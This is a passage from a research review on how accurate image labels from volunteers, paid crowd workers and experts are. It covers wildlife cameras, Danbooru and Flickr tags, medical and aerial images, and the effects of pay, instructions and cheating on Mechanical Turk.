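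Other projects have had less success than Snapshot Serengeti. *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches* compares it with two similar projects, including AmazonCam Tambopata, whose volunteers were right 93.5% of the time. In *Is That a Duiker or Dik Dik Next to the Giraffe?*, Ahuja, Rosser and Grover (2021) cite a review of 63 volunteer projects of many kinds in which only 51% to 62% met a minimum standard of accuracy. They add that the reviewers had different goals from the projects, so the data may still have been good enough for the projects' original purposes.

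These camera projects show that many untrained people, given a short list and a good interface, can together reach the same answer as experts for most common animals. None of the projects gave the same images to paid crowd workers, who might have done as well.

### Smoke from a factory

A project in Pittsburgh compared volunteers with paid workers and found little difference. In *Project RISE*, Hsu, Huang and colleagues (2020) filmed industrial plants that produce coke, a fuel made from coal, and asked local residents whether short clips showed smoke. The main difficulty was telling smoke from steam. Many volunteers confused the two at first, so the team wrote an interactive tutorial that explained the difference and showed where the smoke was. Most volunteers also attended a three-hour workshop.

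Volunteers judged 16 clips at a time. Four of these were gold questions, and the system discarded all 16 answers if a volunteer got any of the four wrong. At least two volunteers judged each clip, with a third to break ties.

To compare the groups, the researchers gave 14 Mechanical Turk workers 720 clips that volunteers had already labelled. The workers received $1.50 for completing the required tutorial and then 25 cents for each set of clips. Five workers judged each set, and the researchers repeatedly drew three of the five answers at random and took the majority. They used their own labels as the reference. "Filtered" workers are those who passed the gold questions on more than 30% of their sets, whereas someone guessing would pass on 7%.

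| Labellers | Precision | Recall | Kappa with the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Filtered crowd workers | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| All crowd workers | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The filtered workers are the fairer comparison, because the volunteers' labels had also passed a check with gold questions. Of the 392 clips with smoke, the volunteers missed about 67 and the filtered workers about 43. But the volunteers wrongly reported smoke in only about 7 clips, compared with about 22 for the workers. The volunteers were more cautious about reporting smoke, even though they lived near a polluting factory and might have been expected to over-report it.

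People can learn to recognise smoke faster than they can learn to tell sparrow species apart. A tutorial can explain how smoke differs from steam, and gold questions can confirm that a worker has understood. The crowd workers in the bird quiz could look at pictures of every possible species, yet most still could not tell them apart. In Pittsburgh, the volunteers had no initial advantage because neither group started with much relevant knowledge.

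The study is small, with 14 workers and one kind of yes-or-no question. The researchers had trained most of the volunteers in person, which could have made their labels agree more closely with the reference. The workers still matched that agreement, and finished in about 12 hours. The volunteers' contributions came in over a year, and 7 of the 60 volunteers provided 86% of the contributions that passed the check.

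### How fans tag illustrations on Danbooru

Fans of anime and manga, the Japanese styles of animation and comics, have uploaded and tagged illustrations on the website Danbooru since 2005. In *Illustrious*, Park, Koh and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on these illustrations and put the collection at more than 8 million images.

The person who uploads an illustration adds the first tags, and other members can add or correct tags. Some tags name the artist, the series or the characters. Others describe what the picture shows, such as "smile" or "long hair", or the file itself, such as its resolution. Members also write tag definitions so that people apply the tags consistently.

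Links between tags replace or add some tags automatically. An alias replaces a word with the preferred word for the same thing. An implication adds a broader tag, so typing "straw hat" also adds "hat". These links keep the vocabulary consistent, but they can't help if nobody noticed the hat. The site has no fixed procedure like COCO's, in which eight people search every image, so an error lasts until a member notices it and cares enough to fix it.

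Danbooru's images have many more tags than those in most datasets. The site had about 2.9 million images with an average of 26 tags each at the end of 2017, and 4.9 million with an average of about 33 by the end of 2021. Some of these tags are not separate human judgements about the picture, because the site adds them automatically when another tag implies them or because they describe only the file.

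Even 33 tags leave out much of what an image shows. By the end of 2017, members had created about 333,000 different tags, making nearly a trillion possible pairs of an image and a tag, and had filled in 77.5 million of them. Almost all the remaining pairs are empty because the tag does not apply, but nobody has checked them one by one. An illustration with a small umbrella in the background may lack the tag "umbrella" because the tagger overlooked it or thought it too minor to mention.

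A missing tag may not have existed when the illustration was uploaded. Members added about 32,000 new tags in 2018, and older images get a new tag only if someone goes back and adds it. A developer who treats every absent tag as a "no" will therefore train a model on some images that show an umbrella but are labelled as not having one.

Park and colleagues found that many images had very few tags, even some that showed several characters, so important features went unrecorded. Some tags also had two meanings. "Doctor", for example, could refer to the profession or to a particular character, and an early version of their model confused the two.

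They did not measure how common these problems are. No published study appears to have independently checked what share of Danbooru's tags are wrong or missing, and there is no controlled comparison with paid labellers. Such a test would need a fixed list of tags and a sample of images that people had checked for every tag on the list. The bird results suggest that fans probably have a large advantage in naming characters and series, which take years of watching and reading to learn, but little or none in spotting a hat, where the number of people who look may matter more than whether they are fans.

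### Tags on Flickr photographs

On Flickr, photographers tag their own pictures. *Image Classification and Retrieval from User-Supplied Tags* (Izadinia, Farhadi and colleagues, 2014) measured missing tags by comparing the photographers' tags with NUS-WIDE, a dataset of about 270,000 Flickr images that university and high school students labelled for 81 concepts.

When one of the 81 concepts applied to a photograph, the photographer had supplied the matching tag only 38% of the time. The rate was 94% for "cat" but 2% for "person". People who photograph a cat usually want others to know that it is a cat, but few mention that a family picture contains people. Photographers also often left out things that were not the main subject, such as clouds or buildings.

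The tags that photographers did supply were right only 62% of the time, although the study also found that photographers add a given tag to only about 1% of the images where it does not apply. An average photograph shows only about two of the 81 concepts, leaving about 79 that could be tagged falsely, so even a very low rate of false tags produces a large share of the total. Tags in the first two places on a photographer's list were right about 65% of the time, compared with about 35% for those in twentieth place or later.

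Both figures depend on the students' labels, which also contain errors. To save effort, the students did not judge every image for every concept. In the part of NUS-WIDE used for testing, 431 images have the label "cars", but only 177 of these also have the label "vehicle". Some of the photographers' "false" tags are also reasonable. Many of the pictures that only the photographers tagged "cat" show lions, tigers or people in cat costumes.

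Flickr's figures should not be applied to Danbooru, because Flickr photographers tag for personal reasons, often to help friends or strangers find their pictures, and no community checks the tags against shared definitions. On both sites, though, people tag what interests them. Bird photographers on Flickr got the species right for about 81% of the pictures in CUB's searches. They presumably cared more about the bird's name than most people care about whether a holiday picture shows a building.

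### Paid annotators also leave tags out

Professional labelling can also leave tags missing. The iMet Collection 2020 contains 226,966 photographs of works in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art and lists 3,474 possible attributes, such as materials, countries and subjects. Subject experts or annotators from a supplier assigned the attributes. The annotators could consult the museum's online catalogue, and their instructions were to add what they could see in the picture.

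The median image in the iMet Collection 2020 has only four attributes. In *Cleaning and Structuring the Label Space of the iMet Collection 2020*, Nguyen and Kim (2021) found that the attributes given to an image were almost always accurate but often incomplete. For example, one porcelain piece is decorated with several kinds of flower, but its only flower attribute is "roses", although the list of available attributes includes other flowers and a general "flowers" attribute. Nguyen and Kim chose their examples by hand and gave no overall rate of omissions.

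The list itself also caused problems. Nguyen and Kim found more than 100 pairs of material attributes with the same meaning, such as "watercolor" and "watercolour". Eight training images have the attribute "bronze gilt" and nine others have "bronze-gilt". Of the 682 works labelled "black chalk", only one is also labelled "black", and none of the six labelled "black chalk on blue paper" is also labelled "black chalk".

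Nguyen and Kim propose fixing this by merging the duplicates and adding the broader label whenever an annotator has chosen a narrower one. Danbooru's aliases and implications already do both. The museum's annotators may well know more about art than the fans do, but they worked from a list of labels that nobody had cleaned up, while the fans maintain their list as they use it.

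## Can lay crowds label medical and aerial images?

Lay crowds can match experts on some medical images if the relevant feature is visible without training or can be learned from a few examples. In a breast cancer study from 2026, players who had never worked with tissue images classified cells about as accurately as pathologists. But in two studies of chest scans, more than half of paid workers' submissions were unusable. Some reported successes are weak evidence about lay people because many crowd members were clinicians or medical students. In a study of building damage in aerial photographs, school pupils' labels needed more correction when the images were less detailed.

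### Cells that anyone can see

In *Crowdsourcing Image Annotation for Nucleus Detection and Segmentation in Computational Pathology*, Irshad, Montaser-Kouhsari and colleagues (2015) asked crowd workers at three skill levels to find cell nuclei in 810 microscope images of tissue and, as a separate task, to outline them. The workers came from CrowdFlower, a platform that passed tasks on to many other sites. Research fellows and software did the same tasks. Pathologists' annotations served as the reference but covered only 80 images in the first task and 63 in the second. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, as percentages.

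| Annotators | Finding nuclei | Outlining nuclei |
|---|---|---|
| Research fellows | 93.7 | 65.9 |
| Crowd workers, level 1 | 87.8 | 60.9 |
| Crowd workers, level 2 | 88.5 | 60.9 |
| Crowd workers, level 3 | 87.3 | 66.4 |
| Software | 87.0 | 65.4 |

The crowd found nuclei fairly well, but hardly better than the software did. Level 3 crowd workers outlined nuclei as well as the fellows did, though neither group's outlines closely matched the pathologists'. Crowd workers did best on small images of 400 by 400 pixels and much worse on larger ones. Larger images contain more nuclei, so workers may have tired or skipped some.

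Workers can even make fewer gross mistakes on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Gurari, Sameki and Betke (2016), in *Investigating the Influence of Data Familiarity to Improve the Design*, paid Mechanical Turk workers 2 cents to outline the main object in an image. Five workers outlined each of 100 everyday photographs and 305 biomedical images, most of them showing cells. Of the 500 outlines for everyday photographs, 25 almost entirely missed the reference region (an IoU below 0.2), compared with 4 of the 1,525 for biomedical images.

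Gurari and colleagues attribute the difference to ambiguity. Someone who sees a basket of eggs may outline one egg, all the eggs or the basket, whereas a cell looks like a single object to someone who cannot name its parts. When the researchers turned the everyday photographs upside down, which made the objects harder to recognise, workers outlined them better and faster. However, every image had one dominant object, so the study shows that lay people can trace an unfamiliar shape but not that they can find a subtle sign of disease.

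### Why most airway annotations were unusable

Doctors measure the airways in chest CT scans to follow diseases such as cystic fibrosis, and measuring one scan takes 8 to 16 hours. Cheplygina, Perez-Rovira and colleagues (2017), in *Early Experiences with Crowdsourcing Airway Annotations in Chest CT*, tried giving this work to Mechanical Turk workers. In cross-section, an airway looks like a dark circle inside a light ring. Workers drew one ellipse around the dark opening and another around the ring, and earned 10 cents for ten images. To take part, they needed 100 completed tasks and a 90% acceptance rate, but did not have to pass a test on images with known answers.

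The first trial used one child's scan and collected 900 annotations of 90 images. The researchers' filter rejected 610 annotations (67.8%), mostly because they did not contain a pair of ellipses. This figure probably overstates the workers' errors. Workers were supposed to draw one small circle in a corner if they saw no airway, and some images showed no airway. The filter rejected these circles along with the real mistakes.

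Of the rejected annotations, 445 contained a single ellipse. In 244 of these, the worker had adjusted the ellipse, apparently trying to mark something. The other 201 could be spam or correct reports that no airway was visible. If all 201 were correct, the unusable share would fall to 45%.

In *Crowdsourcing Airway Annotations in Chest Computed Tomography Images* (2020), Cheplygina, Perez-Rovira and colleagues repeated the test with 577 workers and scans from 24 patients. The new instructions put more emphasis on drawing two ellipses. One researcher had also removed images without a clearly visible airway, so "no airway" was no longer a correct answer. Workers annotated each of the 1,026 remaining images 20 times, and 57.2% of the results were still invalid.

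Every worker produced at least one valid result, so deliberate spam is unlikely to explain most of the failures. Many workers drew only one ellipse. A tool that required one ellipse inside another would have caught this mistake immediately, as Cheplygina and colleagues suggest.

The valid annotations were useful but not as good as an expert's. The researchers took the median of the workers' measurements for each airway and calculated the correlation between these medians and an expert's measurements, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship.

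| Measurement | Crowd and expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the opening | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Area including the wall | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Wall as a share of the total area | 0.57 | 0.70 |

Choosing the worker closest to the expert for each airway raised the first figure only to 0.86, so a better way of combining the answers could not have closed that gap. Results also varied widely between patients, with correlations for the wall's share of the area ranging from 0.07 to 0.75. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a consistent error, since workers who drew every opening 20% too large could still score 1. In the first trial, workers did tend to draw the openings too large.

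### Screening the users of a medical app

Two more favourable studies used DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for cash prizes by labelling medical images. Both research teams included staff of Centaur Labs, the company that makes the app.

In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* (Duggan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), users of an app classified short ultrasound clips as having no B-lines (bright streaks that can indicate fluid in the lungs), separate B-lines or merged ones. The app offered a tutorial and showed users the accepted answer after some clips. An answer counted only if the user had recently matched at least 80% of these accepted answers. This left 34,363 of the 99,238 answers, from 114 of the 426 users.

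Six experts labelled the same 198 test clips, and their majority vote was the reference. The crowd's majority vote matched it slightly more often than the average expert did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

| Reference label | Clips | Crowd's vote | Average expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No B-lines | 138 | 99.3% | 91.5% |
| Separate B-lines | 36 | 50.0% | 63.9% |
| Merged B-lines | 24 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
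| All clips | 198 | 87.9% | 85.0% |

Each expert's own vote helped decide the reference labels, which raised the experts' scores. When Duggan and colleagues compared each expert with the other five instead, the experts' average fell to 80.8%, against 87.4% for the crowd. However, the crowd's score benefited from the mix of clips, 70% of which had no B-lines. The crowd was right only half the time on separate B-lines, which are the subtler finding.

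The comparison is also between one expert and many users. The crowd's label for each clip combined about 41 counted answers, although seven would have been nearly as good. Of the 114 users whose answers counted, 53% reported medical experience, and they supplied 65% of the counted answers, so this was not a lay crowd.

*Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* (Kentley, Weber and colleagues, 2023) used the app to label magnified photographs of moles and melanomas. Twenty experts had first labelled 248 images for 31 detailed features, with five experts per image, but agreed poorly on many of the features. The team therefore merged the 31 features into nine broader ones, dropped three that were still unsuitable, and asked users whether each of the other six was present. The researchers counted answers only from users who got at least 83% right on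 images where the experts had largely agreed.

Seven dermatologists used the app in the same way, and five of them labelled each feature. The table gives median kappa values. Its last column compares individual users with the majority vote of five dermatologists.

| Feature | Between dermatologists | Between users | Users and dermatologists' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
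| Globules (larger spots) | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Lines | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Network structures | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Regression structures (scar-like or speckled areas) | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Blood vessels | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The high values in the last column do not mean that users were better than dermatologists. A majority vote is more consistent than one person's answers, so a single dermatologist would probably also agree with the majority vote more than with another individual.

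For blood vessels, users agreed with one another more than with the dermatologists, which suggests that they made some of the same mistakes. The tutorial left out several forms that vessels can take, so better examples might have helped.

The test was easier than ordinary work because clinicians had supplied the images as excellent examples of particular features. The agreement figures also seem to include images used to train and screen the users, which made up 218 of the 248 vessel images. As with the ultrasound clips, many users were not lay people. Of the 190 who gave their background, 60% were clinicians or medical students.

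### A 2026 test with a better reference

*Crowdsourcing enables robust cell annotation for breast cancer pathology* (Klöckner, Cesur and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about people without medical training. The researchers recruited 280 people to play Tilly, a game in which players sort cells into tumour cells, lymphocytes (a kind of immune cell) and fibroblasts (which build connective tissue). Short tutorials explain how the cells differ, for example that lymphocytes are small and round while fibroblasts are spindle-shaped.

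Players saw only ordinary images of stained tissue. The two pathologists who made the reference also saw a second image of the same tissue, in which fluorescent markers showed the proteins in each cell. The researchers could therefore test both lay players and pathologists who used the ordinary images against this reference, instead of assuming that the pathologists were right.

| Group | People | Accuracy of majority vote | F1 score on fibroblasts |
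|---|---|---|---|
| No experience of pathology images | 227 | 82% | 0.41 |
| Medical students, researchers and similar | 42 | 83% | 0.47 |
| Pathologists | 11 | 83% | 0.46 |

The lay players' labels had a median of 16 votes per cell, compared with five for the pathologists. The pathologists agreed with one another more (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 against 0.53), so one pathologist is probably still more reliable than one player. The lay players labelled all 8,045 cells, and the pathologists labelled 1,700 of them.

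Lay labels can be as good as experts' labels and still not be very accurate. No group was good at recognising fibroblasts. When the majority of pathologists called a cell a fibroblast, they were right only 42% of the time. A model trained on the marker-based labels reached 90% accuracy on new cells without seeing the markers, so the ordinary images seem to contain clues that people missed.

The game may have hidden some of the pathologists' advantage. About 15% of the items were other types of cell or not cells at all, but players had no category for them and could only say they did not recognise the cell. Several of the researchers are affiliated with ChangeGamers, the company that runs the game.

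### Turning identification into visual matching

When a question requires specialist knowledge, a requester can sometimes replace it with one that requires only careful looking. This is called task conversion. For example, "Which species is this?" might become "Which of these pictures does it resemble?"

He, van Ossenbruggen and de Vries (2013), in *Do you need experts in the crowd?*, tested lay labelling on images of fish filmed on Taiwanese coral reefs. Three marine biologists with 10 to 30 years' experience of these fish first named the species in 190 images. Even they often disagreed about species, with a kappa between pairs of biologists of only 0.48 to 0.67, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for families. In 45 of the 570 answers, the biologist named only a family or a broader group. Some species differ mainly in size, which viewers cannot judge without knowing how far the fish was from the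 camera.

Players without this knowledge saw each fish beside up to seven textbook pictures. They clicked the matching species, or "others" if none looked right, and received points according to how many biologists had given the same answer. In the first experiment, which had 22 players, the correct species was always among the pictures. In the second, which had 32, the researchers removed the correct species from the choices for a quarter of the images. The table shows how closely the players' majority vote agreed with each biologist.

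| Comparison | Kappa for species | Kappa for family |
|---|---|---|
| Between biologists | 0.48–0.67 | 0.75–0.85 |
| Players, correct species always shown | 0.55–0.65 | 0.72–0.83 |
| New players, correct species sometimes missing | 0.45–0.65 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Returning players, correct species sometimes missing | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.80 |

When the correct species was always shown, the players agreed with the biologists about as well as the biologists agreed with one another. When the correct species could be missing, new players did worse, but the four players who had taken part in the first experiment did better than the new players.

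Players also improved with practice. Their average score, where 1 means always choosing the biologists' favourite, rose from 0.42 on the first image of a species to 0.70 by the twenty-fifth, even though these were different images. But images also came up repeatedly within a session, after players had received points based on the biologists' answers, so some of the agreement with the biologists may come from remembering those answers.

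Task conversion still needs expertise to choose the pictures. He et al. chose them using the biologists' labels, which would not exist for new images. They expected software to take over this step but did not test it. The choice of pictures matters a great deal. In the sparrow quiz described earlier, crowd workers did badly even though they had pictures of all 37 possible species.

### Visibility, examples and screening

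No study changed these conditions one at a time, so their effects have to be judged by comparing different projects.

| Task | How labellers learned | Screening on known answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airways | Written instructions | None | 57% to 68% of annotations unusable |
| Lung ultrasound | Tutorial and feedback | At least 80% right | Similar to single experts overall, weaker on separate B-lines |
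| Skin features | Tutorial and practice images | At least 83% right | Good agreement on six broad features |
| Breast cells | Tutorials and reminders | None | Similar to pathologists, but all weak on fibroblasts |
| Reef fish | Example pictures and feedback | None | Similar to biologists if the correct species was shown |

The visibility of a structure seems to limit how well any crowd can label it. Most people can find a nucleus, but both crowds and experts had trouble with fibroblasts and separate B-lines. Examples help if they cover the forms labellers will see, and feedback helps further. In the ultrasound study, individual users reached about 80% agreement with the reference after roughly 75 test clips.

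The evidence for screening is more mixed. A short test would probably have helped with the airways by exposing workers who did not realise they had to draw two ellipses. But the breast cell and fish projects did well without screening. When Klöckner and colleagues trained a model only on labels from the best 30% of players, its accuracy stayed at 82%. Their players had chosen a game about cancer research, whereas strangers paid by the task have more reason to rush. Unscreened crowd workers also did badly at outlining surgical instruments, a task that needed no medical knowledge.

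### Building damage seen from the air

School pupils did most of the labelling in the largest of these projects, which Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026) describe in *Looks Can be Deceiving*. The 187 annotators were 179 pupils, who received guest lectures and community service hours in return, and eight university students on the research team, who also worked as reviewers. They judged how badly hurricanes and other disasters had damaged buildings, and produced 74,128 building labels from drone, crewed aircraft and satellite images.

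The pupils had about seven minutes of instruction, then labelled for 45 minutes with live feedback. They did not have to pass a test, and only one person labelled each piece of an image. A single reviewer then approved, corrected or rejected the labels. Finally, a committee checked every building and decided its final label.

| Image source | Detail per pixel | Labels the committee changed, compared with the annotators' | Labels the committee changed after one review |
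|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | About 3 cm | Unknown | 6.9% |
| Crewed aircraft | About 15 cm | 25.3% | 14.1% |
| Satellite | About 30 cm | 37.0% | 20.9% |

The first drone figure is unknown because the annotation software did not keep the original labels. For the other two sources, one review reduced disagreement with the committee by about 44%.

Reviewers were better at correcting labels than at noticing which ones needed correction. When a reviewer changed a label, the committee accepted the new one 83% of the time for crewed aircraft and 77% for satellites. But the committee also changed 13.5% of the labels that reviewers had left alone for crewed aircraft and 20.3% for satellites, and these changes made up most of its corrections.

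Compared with the committee, the annotators tended to underestimate damage in images from crewed aircraft and overestimate it in satellite images. Correcting all the labels in the same direction would therefore make one of the two sets worse.

Poorer detail is a likely reason for the higher satellite figures, but its effect cannot be isolated because the three sources covered different sets of disasters and mostly different people labelled the images from each. No trained damage assessors labelled the same images from scratch, so it is unclear how much better experts would have done.

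Manzini and colleagues recommend concentrating review on the less detailed images and relying on group decisions rather than a single reviewer's. The revision rates support the first recommendation but are not a proper test of the second, because the committee's decisions are the reference and nobody checked them against inspections on the ground.

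## Why do crowd workers' labels go wrong?

Apart from gaps in their knowledge, crowd workers mislabel images because the rules are unclear, the pay rewards speed and some workers cheat. When researchers varied the rules and the pay for one image-labelling job, exact rules raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points, while a large bonus raised it by only 2. The amount of cheating depends heavily on the task, and filters based on workers' approval rates do little to prevent it. Most of the evidence comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where the quality of survey data fell in 2018. The site has since closed, and at least two of its rivals seem to have far fewer careless workers.

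### Exact rules helped more than a bonus

For *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) asked 307 people on Prolific whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for wheelchair users. One group received only a vague standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. A second group received exact rules, which allowed no steps, accepted a doorstep of up to 2 centimetres and required a handrail on every ramp. A third group received these rules without the 2-centimetre limit or the handrail requirement.

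Everyone earned £4.50. Some people in each group could also earn a £3 bonus if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers were right. Someone with 75% accuracy had about a 53% chance of winning it, and someone with 85% accuracy had about an 82% chance, so these people had a good reason to take extra care.

| Condition | Correct answers | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Vague standard | 74.9% | 2.56 seconds |
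| Exact rules | 85.6% | 2.95 seconds |
| No bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 seconds |
| Bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 seconds |

The bonus made people 27% slower but hardly more accurate. It made a statistically significant difference only for people with exact rules, who reached 86.7% accuracy. The others may have tried just as hard without knowing what to look for. The incomplete rules brought accuracy to only 76.8%, so most of the gain came from the details they left out.

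One of the researchers had set the correct labels by applying the exact rules. An annotator who sensibly accepted a gentle ramp without a handrail was therefore marked wrong under a rule that only one group had seen. The experiment measures how well instructions convey what the requester wants, which may differ from what a wheelchair user would say. Scoring by a rule that most groups had not seen may also explain why longer instructions helped here but not in the surgical instrument test, where even the shortest instructions defined an instrument.

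### Mixed evidence on higher pay

In 2008, Sorokin and Forsyth ran some of the first paid image-labelling experiments on Mechanical Turk, asking workers to identify people in images and varying the reward. Eickhoff and de Vries (2011) report in *How Crowdsourcable is Your Task?* that very low rewards attracted few workers and slowed the job down, while very high rewards attracted more inefficient and dishonest workers. They describe a strong link between pay and quality. Sorokin's own slides, which Hays reproduces in *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing*, instead present pay mainly as a way to get work done sooner, with less effect on quality.

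Very high pay can backfire, plausibly because workers rush through well-paid tasks to finish as many as possible before others take them all. One Mechanical Turk worker gave this explanation in a survey for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023). Respondents also said that higher pay and bonuses increased their effort, but some trusted a bonus only if the requester had a good reputation.

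Higher pay improved accuracy in a spot-the-difference task described in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015). The study randomly assigned 800 workers to four payment schemes. Those with higher base pay found more differences than those with lower base pay (p = 0.030), and so did those who received an unexpected bonus (p = 0.047). The analysis included six comparisons, so these p-values are only modest evidence. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022) cites other studies with conflicting results. Quality rose with pay in some, rose and then fell in one, and did not change in several.

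Dataset makers often don't report what they paid workers, so published datasets can't show whether pay affects label quality. *A Survey of Crowdsourcing in Medical Image Analysis* (2019) found that 34% of the papers it reviewed gave no information about wages and another 34% reported paying 10 cents or less per annotation.

Motives other than money seem to have only a small effect on accuracy. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), workers marked the centres of cells in images. Knowing that the work had a medical purpose raised accuracy by 3.9% among American workers, a marginally significant result, and had no effect among Indian workers.

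### Piecework rewards speed

A worker paid 5 cents an image earns $6 an hour at 30 seconds an image and $12 at 15 seconds, so if no one checks the work, they can double their wage by working faster and less carefully. If the pay is the same whether an image contains one object or twelve, workers also have an incentive to leave objects unlabelled, because each extra box takes time and earns nothing.

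*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) studied workers who marked objects in images. The more objects an image contained, the less time workers spent on each one, and they could miss the small ones. Piecework may therefore contribute to the missing objects in detection datasets, although in-house annotators miss objects too.

Paying workers for the extra effort did not make their labels more accurate. In one version, a worker who accurately labelled an image with 12 objects earned 8 cents plus a 40-cent bonus. This did no better than the ordinary method, possibly because workers would not do so much work without guaranteed payment. When crowded images were instead advertised at a higher price, workers chose them first, but their labels were still no more accurate than with the ordinary method. Feedback during the job, based on images with known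 answers, helped significantly more than adjusting the pay. It helped even more when poor results had consequences for the worker.

### Repetitive tasks attract cheats

Some workers make no attempt to do the task. Eickhoff and de Vries studied such workers in two text jobs on Mechanical Turk and CrowdFlower. The first was the familiar, repetitive task of judging whether a web page was relevant to a search query. In the second, workers answered questions about their own experience and judged whether a page suited children of various ages. Eickhoff and de Vries decided by hand who had cheated, using known answers, agreement with other workers, the time taken and a trick question about the page's language.

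Only 2% of workers cheated on the children's job, compared with 38% on the relevance job. Cheating on relevance is easy because most pages are irrelevant, so a worker who always answers "irrelevant" is usually right, like the labeller who never looks for herons. The researchers then changed the relevance job step by step:

| Version of the relevance job | Share of cheats |
|---|---|
| No gold questions | 38% |
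| Gold questions, ten queries about one page | 29% |
| Gold questions, ten pages for one query | About 20% |
| Gold questions, a new page and query each time | About 17% |
| The same, with workers from developed countries only | About 5% |

Varying the material discouraged cheating because workers could no longer repeat the same actions quickly. Eickhoff and de Vries also cite earlier advice to design tasks so that cheating takes about as long as honest work.

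Image labelling is often repetitive. ImageNet's workers, for example, checked a set of pictures for a single category. Mixing categories might deter cheats, but it would also make honest workers keep switching between definitions. Eickhoff and de Vries accept that such variety would be counterproductive with trusted annotators.

Unusable work is not always dishonest, as the misunderstood instructions in the airway study showed.

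### What worker filters miss

Requesters usually try to exclude careless workers by setting a minimum approval rate, but a high rate may only mean that nobody checked the work. Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) describe a policy that gave requesters 30 days to approve or reject a task before it was approved automatically. Eickhoff and de Vries add that requesters often accept everything and discard the bad answers later, so cheats keep their good records. A worker could also open a requester account, post easy tasks and complete them to raise their own approval rate.

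Raising the required approval rate from 95% to 99% made hardly any difference to cheating in the relevance job. The surgical instrument test required a 98% approval rate and still received about 20% spam.

Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, found a similar weakness in workers' answers to a personality survey with 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Among 400 unfiltered workers on Mechanical Turk, 47.6% tended to give similar answers to both statements in a pair, a sign that they were not reading the statements. Among 600 workers with more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%, the share was still 42.7%.

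A qualifying test can show whether someone understands the task, but it can't guarantee effort afterwards. Workers may also learn to recognise check questions hidden in the work. Barends and de Vries, in *Noncompliant responding*, analysed five Mechanical Turk datasets and found that some workers may answer the checks properly and the other questions carelessly. In image labelling, gold questions (checks with known answers) are safer if they look exactly like the rest of the job.

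Restricting the job to certain countries was the most effective filter in the relevance experiment, but it increased the time needed from several hours to almost a week. Eickhoff and de Vries also dislike excluding more than 80% of the world's population and prefer to deter cheats through the design of the task. Workers can get around country restrictions by hiding their location. *Shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, an audit of 38 surveys with 24,930 respondents, links poor data to respondents who hid their location.

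### Mechanical Turk's decline

Chmielewski and Kucker (2020), in *An MTurk Crisis?*, ran four waves of a survey before, during and after the summer of 2018. Starting that summer, more participants failed checks on their answers, a widely used personality test became less reliable, and the researchers could no longer reproduce some well-established findings. Excluding participants who failed the checks fixed much of the problem.

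Screening was less effective by 2024, when Kay collected the data on pairs of contradictory statements. On Mechanical Turk, more than 96% of the pairs were positively correlated, meaning people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite. Removing people who answered too quickly, repeated the same answer or failed attention checks did not solve the problem.

The highest estimates, from studies Kay cites, put the share of careless workers between 74% and 97%, and they need caution. The 97% figure comes from a mental health survey that classed only 14 of 529 respondents as genuine. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, object to applying that result to the whole site and hold researchers responsible for designing studies that produce good data.

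All these studies used surveys, and no published study appears to have repeated the same image-labelling job before and after 2018. The decline may have been smaller for images, since a requester can check a box around a car more easily than an opinion. The spam in the surgical test shows that image tasks on the site also had a serious problem, but not whether it was getting worse.

### Passing the work to an AI model

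Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of workers used a language model when asked to summarise research abstracts on Mechanical Turk. They based this on the workers' keystrokes and on software that recognises machine-written text. They warn that the estimate may not apply to tasks less suited to language models. Others have since repeated the upper figure as if it described Mechanical Turk as a whole. For example, TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) repeats it without mentioning that it concerns a single summarising task.

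No comparable estimate seems to exist for image labelling. Workers can now give a photograph to a multimodal language model and ask what it shows, so category labels and tags are the most exposed. Neither detection method would help much, because a click or a single word leaves few keystrokes and no distinctive prose. The model may well identify a species more accurately than the worker would, but workers who consult the same model may repeat its mistakes, as iNaturalist users may when they accept the same AI suggestion.

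### Low pay and rejected work

Workers put much of the blame for poor labels on requesters and the site. Unclear instructions are as much a problem for them as for the professional annotators Rädsch and colleagues surveyed. In the wheelchair study, people given exact rules reported trouble with 14 images on average, compared with 18 for those given the vague standard.

Mechanical Turk paid only for approved tasks, so a worker who misread an ambiguous instruction could also lose the fee and have their approval rate fall. Kauffman, who helped organise the site's workers, describes mass rejections of completed work and account suspensions caused by faulty algorithms. Workers who fear rejection have good reason to guess what the requester expects instead of reporting that an image is unclear.

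Most of the work also paid less than workers considered reasonable. Respondents in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* wanted at least $13.72 an hour on average, whereas the crowd in Nowak and Rüger's photograph study earned little more than a dollar an hour at first. People who depend on such rates have to work fast. This testimony explains why careful people might make errors, but it does not measure how many errors low pay or rejection causes. The experiments on pay suggest that a higher rate alone would not prevent most errors.

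### Do the findings apply to other marketplaces?

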